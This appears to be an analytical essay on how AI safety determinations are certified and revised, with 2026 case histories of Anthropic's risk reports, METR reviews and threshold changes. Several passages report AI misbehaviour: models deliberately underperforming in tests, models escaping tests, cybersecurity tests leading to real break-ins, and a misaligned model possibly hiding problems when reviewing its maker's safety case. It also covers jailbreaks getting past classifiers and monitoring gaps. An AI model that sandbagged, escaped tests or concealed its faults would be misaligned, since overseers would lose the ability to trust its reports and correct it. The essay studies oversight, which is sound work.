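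In 2026 the White House vetted two AI models without such a procedure, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private talks, with new restrictions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody outside knows what made the model dangerous or what later made it acceptable. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but considers it better than what happened here, because an agency with a mandate from Congress must give technical reasons and hear appeals.

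### The case for approval before release

The simplest argument for approval is that developers have a conflict of interest. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem was ready to fly, and that drug companies do not judge their own clinical trials. Boeing is an awkward example, because *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) attributes part of the blame for the 737 MAX disasters to an underfunded aviation regulator and to extensive reliance on companies certifying their own systems. An approval regime can turn back into self-certification if the authority lacks the staff to check what it receives.

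Requiring approval also changes what evidence firms produce. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse approval and usually wants more proof than the firm would, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A firm with other products in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the view that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The report calls fines a weaker incentive because rich technology firms budget for them.

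If the tests work, approval shortens the time that faults go undetected by exposing some of them before anyone uses the product. It does less about faults that appear later. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to further studies five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite. An authority may also hesitate to withdraw a product it has approved.

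### Does AI meet the conditions for approval?

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule | A model whose behaviour changes with fine-tuning, tools and safeguards |
| Identifiable firms | The company that submits the application | The original developers are well known; firms that modify or deploy models are harder to track |
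| Tests that measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Registered trials | Mostly internal tests, with uneven disclosure |
| Visible development | Doctors and insurers rarely handle unlisted drugs | Large training runs need data centres; modifications may not |
| A supportive industry and institutions | A manageable number of firms, backed by the medical professions | Few leading developers, but auditors and professional standards are new |

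AI comes closest on the identity of the leading developers and the visibility of large training runs. The EU and California already use the amount of training computation to decide which models their rules cover. Lawmakers could make testing more visible by requiring access, but large-scale inspection requires many staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

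An AI product is harder to define than a drug. DeepMind's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only the language model, so an approval based on them would have provided little information about the other ten components of the deployed system. Regulators learn about a drug by pooling the experience of thousands of patients who took the same molecule. An agency cannot simply pool reports about an AI model, because they may concern versions with different instructions, tools and filters.

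AI falls furthest short on tests. Much testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and it tends to cover only dangers the testers have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. More precise methods exist for narrower systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that an authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances to cover, and that the developer show statistically that its system stays within the limit. The method produces a usable certificate for automatic emergency braking in cars, where it is clear what counts as a failure. The paper leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

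So approval currently suits a braking system much better than a general chatbot. Carpenter and Ezell name enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks as the greatest obstacles, but they do not think either is permanent. US drug law began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale and added premarket review only in the 1930s, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Lighter AI rules might produce similar knowledge. They acknowledge that the worst harm could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which supports requiring approval for frontier AI, also recommends that governments make several preparations first.

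### Licensed private certifiers

Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. They propose "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required outcomes and licenses several private regulators. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, but can choose and switch between them based on cost and efficiency. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcomes and revokes the licences of those that don't. It might then have to oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

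For self-driving cars, the government could compare accident rates among the companies that each regulator oversees. In Hadfield and Clark's more detailed example, on biological weapons, developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company whose work gives high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make listed toxins. An expert group would decide what "high confidence" means. This is a much weaker check than accident rates, because a lax certifier and a strict one would have the same record until an attack occurred. The experts would therefore mostly have to judge the certifiers' methods.

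LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's credit rating could go to another. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this precedent, and add that the rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. AI certifiers could have an even stronger reason to be lenient, because if only two or three companies build a certain kind of model, a certifier that loses one client might lose half its income.

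To stop companies from choosing the certifiers they pay, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose and pay the certifier. A company could object to a certifier only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under reforms that included random assignment and central payment, which supports the proposal. LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

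Lawmakers have started to adopt private certification, though usually without a common fund. Kalkar and colleagues describe several US state laws from 2026. California's SB 813 lets the state designate verification organisations but does not require anyone to hire one. Connecticut will try out up to five such bodies, and Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed by licensed organisations every six months. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill, which relies on registered evaluators, would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

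The White House has preferred voluntary outside audits. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord that included such audits, which President Trump described as "self-policing" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no legal force (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the pledge does not limit how long a wrong determination can stand.

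### Declaring the assumptions

Whoever certifies a model, the conclusion depends on assumptions about the tests. Evaluators usually cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they give it simpler substitute tasks. If it fails them, they infer that it cannot do the dangerous thing either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, identify three assumptions behind this inference:

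- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to stop development before the dangerous ability emerges. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify all such assumptions, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would have to stop development if the justifications were inadequate.

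They think the three assumptions might be justifiable when people misuse a model, because evaluators can study what human attackers know and can test a version of the model without its safety training. They see no current way to justify the assumptions when a model acts on its own, because it might find a route that no human would consider or deliberately underperform in tests. They want high-risk development to stop unless the assumptions very probably hold, so a strict regulator would have to halt much of the most advanced work. Anyone who doubts that autonomous AI is so dangerous will reject such a halt.

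The duty to publish is useful even without the duty to stop. Suppose a developer declares that its model cannot complete a certain type of cyberattack without expert help. One reproducible demonstration would refute this, and it would be hard to dispute that the first credible evidence appeared on that date. Outsiders would find it harder to refute a general statement that the model is "safe", because it is less specific.

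### How long it takes for reports to accumulate

Part of the delay in revising a determination is simple arithmetic. In this illustration, with invented numbers, an unsafe product causes *h* harms a month. People report a share *r* of them, and investigators correctly attribute a share *a* of the reports to the product. The certifier revises its determination after *k* such reports. Usable reports arrive at a rate of *h* × *r* × *a* a month, so the expected wait is:

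*k* / (*h r a*)

If 10 harms occur each month, 5% of them are reported, and half of those reports are correctly attributed, the certifier receives a usable report every four months on average. If it needs three such reports, the expected wait is 12 months. The first four months are the undetected period and the other eight are the recognition lag. Any decision or uptake lag adds to this total.

The product causes 120 harms on average during this wait. That number equals *k* / (*r a*), so it does not depend on *h*. A product ten times as harmful would lose its certificate ten times sooner, but after the same number of harms.

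The wait also varies a lot. If the harms occur independently and at a steady rate, it exceeds 18 months in about 17% of cases and two years in about 6%. Short product lives make the delay worse. If the developer replaces the model after 10 months and the certifier restarts the count, the third report arrives before the replacement in only 46% of cases. Kalkar and colleagues rightly argue that a finding about one version should not automatically apply to the next. But a certifier that restarts the count of harms with each version could let the same fault persist through several versions.

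The model leaves out mistaken reports, which can be a reason for the certifier to wait for more than one report before acting. A safe product that attracts one plausible but wrong report every six months would lose its certificate after six months on average if *k* = 1, and after 18 months if *k* = 3. The right *k* depends on how reliable the reports are and how much damage an unnecessary withdrawal does.

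Waiting for reports does not work for rare catastrophes. If a model would cause one disaster every ten years, the expected wait is ten years even with perfect reporting and *k* = 1, and the first report comes only after the disaster has happened. Such risks have to be found through testing or near misses.

### When a certifier chooses to withdraw

A certifier with the same evidence as everyone else may still act later, because it does not bear all the costs of being wrong. In a second illustration, *B* is the monthly benefit lost by withdrawing a safe product, *H* is the monthly loss from keeping an unsafe one, and *s* is the share of *H* that the certifier bears. If *p* is the probability that the product is unsafe, withdrawal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and keeping the product costs the certifier *psH*. It withdraws when:

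*p* > *B* / (*B* + *sH*)

Suppose *H* is nine times *B*. A certifier that bears the whole loss withdraws the product once the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 10%, while one that bears a tenth of the loss waits until that probability exceeds about 53%. The second certifier may be honest about the evidence and still keep a product on sale that has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

This threshold also affects *k* in the first model. Suppose the certifier initially puts the chance that the product is unsafe at 2%, and each usable report multiplies the odds by four. Ignoring quiet periods, the probability rises to about 8% after one report, 25% after two and 57% after three. A certifier with the 10% threshold acts on the second report, which arrives after eight months on average. One with the 53% threshold waits for the third, which arrives on average four months later, after 40 more harms.

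The formula assumes that the certifier bears the whole of *B*. This is unfair to developers, because users get much of the benefit from a product and a developer that withdraws it loses only part of *B*. If the developer bears a tenth of both *B* and *H*, its threshold returns to 10%. Competition increases the developer's share of the loss, because customers who can switch to a rival lose little from a withdrawal, while the developer may lose them for good.

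An authority may have the opposite bias. If it takes the full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits, its threshold falls to about 1%, so it would have refused to release the product in the example, which started with a 2% chance of being unsafe. This is the beta-blocker argument with numbers. A private certifier loses a fee if it withdraws a certificate, and it may have little financial reason to do so if the law shields it from liability, as it did the credit rating agencies. Paying certifiers from a common fund removes their fear of losing the client but does not make them pay for harm.

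### What liability, reporting and declared assumptions would change

| Change | Expected wait for reports | Threshold for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Liability raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.5 | Could go either way | Falls from 53% to 18% |
| Incident reporting raises *r* from 0.05 to 0.25 | Falls from 12 months to 2.4 | Stays the same, but the evidence reaches it sooner |
| Declared assumptions lower *k* from 3 to 1 | Falls from 12 months to 4 | Stays the same, but one refutation may be enough to reach it |

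Liability most directly affects the threshold. Lyons expects lawsuits to reveal which uses of AI cause real injury. Lawsuits do give victims a reason to come forward and lawyers a reason to trace the cause, but they also give companies a reason to settle in private and avoid admitting fault, which could lengthen the wait. Insurance passes the loss to an insurer with an interest in measuring it, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the scope of liability determines how far insurers can influence their clients. Neither companies nor insurers can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than they own, so *s* stays below 1 for the largest harms.

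Incident reporting has the most room for improvement in this example. Perfect reporting would cut the wait by a factor of 20, while perfect attribution would only halve it, because *a* is already 0.5. Legal duties to report will achieve less than perfect reporting, because they bind companies, which can report only the incidents they know about. An EU provider that wrongly considers its system exempt will also probably not report, even though the duty still applies. More reporting may also produce more mistaken reports, so the certifier might reasonably raise *k*.

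Declared assumptions help most when they are specific and anyone can test them. They do little against harms that show up only in statistics, such as a hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants, because no single case would refute the developer's claim.

Both models have only one certifier, but many AI products involve one company that trains the model and another that builds the application. Each may bear part of the loss and wait for the other to act. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows that a model's predictions can depend on how it represents the firms involved. An earlier model with one provider and one customer firm predicted that weak safety regulation could backfire, but this effect did not appear when the newer model included bargaining and competition among the customer firms.

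In the models, evidence also arrives whether or not the certifier looks for it. In practice, the certifier often decides which tests to run and which complaints to investigate. If *s* is low, the certifier gains little from discovering a fault that it would then have to fix, so it may not look very hard. Liability could make this worse if courts punish companies more for faults they knew about. Requiring the certifier to run tests and send the results to someone else would help even where the tests are too weak to justify a veto over release.

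## Case histories of frontier developers revising their own risk assessments

In 2026, Anthropic revised two published conclusions about the danger of its models. In August it admitted that a risk rating from February had been too low. In November it announced that it had met a threshold it had reported as unmet in August. Public documents give dates for most of the steps in both cases, including several changes to the threshold itself.

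### Tests, judgement and signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets capability thresholds for four dangers:

- known chemical or biological weapons, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make them;
- novel weapons of the same kinds;
- misalignment, meaning that a model on which people rely heavily might act on aims its developer did not intend;
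- automated research, in which AI speeds up its own development so much that the other dangers arrive very quickly.

Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which states whether the models have crossed the thresholds and rates the remaining risk in words such as "low". Staff experts run the tests and draft the report, and colleagues look for weak points in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only if its case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

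Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance. Since October 2024 it has instead had to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, which gives expert judgement more weight. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. For biological weapons, the company consulted the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte, among others. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that, for automated research, Anthropic used internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

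METR is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes. Anthropic has mostly invited METR's reviews voluntarily. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, the policy does not require the review that might have exposed the mistake. The trust gained the power to demand a review in April 2026, but had not used it by August.

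### Classification as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not established this. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accordingly covers both models that have crossed this capability threshold and those for which crossing it "has not been ruled out".

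The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also searches for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past the safeguards, and pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting one that works across many questions. In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four of them got past it on all eight, which took each of them at least 33 hours and an average of 50.

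A developer that classifies a model as a precaution is still self-certifying, because it decides whether its own protections are good enough. Anthropic's policy at the time required protections that were robust against persistent attempts at misuse. The company interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks, and acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. The red-teaming results were also limited, because the classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and might be easier to defeat.

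OpenAI has used the same approach. Its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. None of these decisions followed a known fault, so they have no recognition lag to measure.

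### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report stated that the company manually vetted users who had access without its bioweapon classifiers. This left out the contractors who rate and test Claude's answers. The classifiers did not run on any of these contractors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. According to Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers.

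The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so Anthropic's usual monitoring had no record of the traffic. The raw transcripts still existed, and the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

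The search is more reassuring about casual misuse than about a determined attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. In that job, dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, they saw about 8% of those and would probably have missed a single malicious one. However, most conversations were short, and Anthropic expects a novice to need weeks of guidance to build a weapon. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk.

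The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first *Risk Report*. The report rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed manual vetting of unfiltered users among the protections. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in February, and corrected that month's rating to "low". It also thought other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

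The February rating therefore stood for about six months, including at least 106 days after the gap had closed. Anthropic's policy did not require a faster correction. It requires an update between reports when a model is significantly more capable or dangerous than earlier ones, but the company can generally wait until the next report to account for a fault in its safeguards.

Anthropic dealt with another fault on the same platforms much faster. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. This access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it had included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. As with the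 missing filters, the fault lasted mainly because the company was unaware of it.

### A conclusion without enough support

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could do long programming tasks to a high standard, but the company judged it far from able to fully automate research. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had already placed Opus 4 below an earlier version of the threshold.

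METR had reviewed that pilot in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. Its review of the automated-research section, in May, was harsher. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, for several reasons:

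- The staff survey was too small, offered overly coarse answers and framed the questions poorly.
- METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.
- Anthropic's summary counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. The review is therefore not evidence that the February determination was false, but a survey this weak might well have produced the same result if the determination had been false.

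Anthropic also relied on staff testimony to explain why Mythos Preview's abilities were far above the earlier trend. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains to human research rather than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company admitting that this was its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly. Researchers may know which ideas were their own, but METR's objection to the survey applies here too, because people are poor judges of how much AI has helped them.

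### Three definitions in five months

Anthropic was changing the threshold while METR was reviewing the February report. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the threshold by comparison with past progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced that definition with two alternative conditions, and the July version made one of them stricter.

| In force from | Anthropic considers the threshold met if |
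|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase |
| 8 July 2026 | As in April, except that progress must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI |

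Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other inputs such as computing power.

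The July change matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose the pace would have halved without AI, and AI keeps it at its historical rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, which could satisfy the April wording. It does not satisfy the July wording, because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. It described both changes as attempts to express its intention better, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

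That explanation is plausible, but the July change also made it harder to meet the threshold, shortly before Anthropic had to report on it. The company publishes the old versions and a list of changes, so outsiders can at least check what it did.

### From "not met" to "met"

The August report, which covers the period up to 15 July, stated that the threshold had not been met. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a large majority of the code merged into its main software, and that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The models already scored so highly on the company's clearest tests that these no longer registered improvements. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the automated-research rating as still "low", but with less conviction. "Still" seems to be a mistake,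 since the February table gives "very low".

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had already argued in July that the effect was larger. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa applied several standard economic models to this figure. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumed that code quality had not changed, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion was right, overall progress might not have doubled.

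METR began a deeper investigation at Anthropic on 12 August, two days before the company published the report, and examined internal data and interviewed staff until 29 October. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

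METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from a company's rate of progress. In May, it had been just as sceptical of the staff survey, which suggested that the risk was low.

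Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from public data because Anthropic had trained several unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two of them finished training between August and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also acknowledged that the index might overstate real improvement, since it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

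Whether this met the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, AI contributed 0.72, and the pace without it would have been 1.18. The actual pace is about 1.6 times that (1.9 ÷ 1.18), short of the required doubling. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.1 times. On these figures, the observed speed-up alone probably did not meet the threshold, but the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects.

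METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the threshold already looked crossed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood under its policy (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

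Five days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. This basis fits the wording in force since April, but it makes the date of crossing hard to establish, because only people inside the company know when they began to expect a doubling. In another review that month, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration, so Anthropic might already have met the threshold when it reported that it had not.

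Meeting the threshold has limited automatic consequences. Anthropic must get outside review of heavily redacted reports and pursue stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". Before February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it now promises to delay them only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. A company that can keep training and selling its models loses less by admitting that it has met a threshold, which may help explain why this admission came so quickly.

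### The misalignment rating

The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because of uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, some of which had led to break-ins at real companies. It repeated the new rating and the reason for it in the documentation for its later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

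In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown problems that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic then argues that the models are bad at acting covertly, that broad misalignment would probably have shown up in tests, and that monitoring would catch many of the remaining problems.

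thezvi objects that if broad misalignment had escaped the tests, the safeguards would probably have missed it too. With invented numbers, a 1% probability and safeguards that miss 10% of the harm give a risk of 0.1% of the full harm. But if a problem that evades the tests also evades the safeguards nine times out of ten, the risk is 0.9%. Anthropic was less confident about safeguards against broad, undetected misalignment than against other kinds, so it had partly allowed for this.

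Before publication, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages and documents to check the draft. According to The Next Web, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the incident redacted. A model's favourable review of its maker's safety case is weak evidence, since a misaligned model might hide problems. Specific criticisms are more useful because staff can check them.

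METR published its review of the section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

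METR accepted the rating based on what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which a more capable model can invalidate. Sixteen days later it reported that the models' abilities were growing about twice as fast as before. No one has shown that the "low" rating is wrong, but it could go out of date before the next scheduled report.

Some published changes only correct the text. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed the alignment risk rating in the summary of its documentation for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. A reader who compared only the summaries would conclude that the company lowered its estimate in June and raised it again in August.

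### Keeping the answer by changing the question

A developer can also keep a determination unchanged by redefining the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model crosses it only if it can replace scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading experts.

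In August, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to report that they had crossed the threshold. But the new wording is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons that could cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19, while the old wording covered only weapons that could cause far more. Anthropic said the change better reflected the threat it was worried about.

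thezvi considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will neglect others. thezvi also expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to need much stronger reasons while a decision is pending. A complete ban on changes would be unwise, since an early threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A developer could avoid much of the suspicion by reporting its models' status under both the old and the new wording for one reporting period.

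Anthropic had made similar changes before. In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to replicate itself and operate independently would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only further assessment. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security had to withstand, arguing that biological misuse by many users was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but the change also reduced what Anthropic had to show when it first applied ASL-3 and certified its security that month.

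### Dates and delays

| Date | Missing contractor filters | Automated-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start of fault | May 2025 | Unknown; no later than 10 November 2026 |
| First credible evidence | April 2026 | 5 November 2026, METR's assessment |
| Acknowledgement | April 2026 internally; 14 August 2026 publicly | 5 November 2026, for the acceleration |
| Formal reclassification | 14 August 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
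| Effect in use | April 2026 | Not yet known |

For the filters, the undetected period was about 11 months, and the recognition lag was less than a month if Anthropic's internal discovery counts as acknowledgement. The decision lag was between 106 and 135 days, depending on the exact date in April. The uptake lag was negative because Anthropic closed the gap before it corrected the rating, so users of the February report relied on a false rating for months after the danger had ended.

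For the automated-research threshold, the recognition lag is zero and the decision lag is five days. Both would be longer if the first credible evidence were dated earlier. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. A critic could treat this as a sign that a doubling was coming, though it did not show that the threshold had been met. Anthropic stated on 14 August that the threshold was unmet and reversed that position 88 days later.

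### More errors or more candour?

The Next Web reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models escaped from tests, but disclosing an incident does not necessarily revise an earlier safety determination. The lack of comparable corrections from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is weak evidence of how often they are wrong. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, so it is unclear who would write such a correction.

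The number of revisions a company publishes depends on how many of its determinations were wrong, how many of those errors it found and how many of the errors it found were published. A company that got two of ten determinations wrong, found one of the errors and published it would have one revision on record, while a company that got six wrong and published none would appear to have made no errors.

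The filter case is evidence of both poor assessment and candour. Anthropic had certified a safeguard without checking that it covered everyone who used its models, and took 11 months to notice. But there were no logs and no known victims, so the company could probably have kept the mistake secret. It says it disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps.

If a company's risk ratings were unbiased, corrections should raise some and lower others. Anthropic's two main rating changes in August were both increases, which could mean the original ratings were too optimistic. Two is a very small sample, though, and only the filter correction concerned the original rating. The new misalignment rating covers newer models and reflects greater uncertainty, so "very low" may have been right in February.

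Independent experts were also slow to recognize AI's effect on research, so developers' self-interest can't fully explain the delay. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Independent experts are particularly likely to make the same mistake as the developer if the developer holds most of the data.

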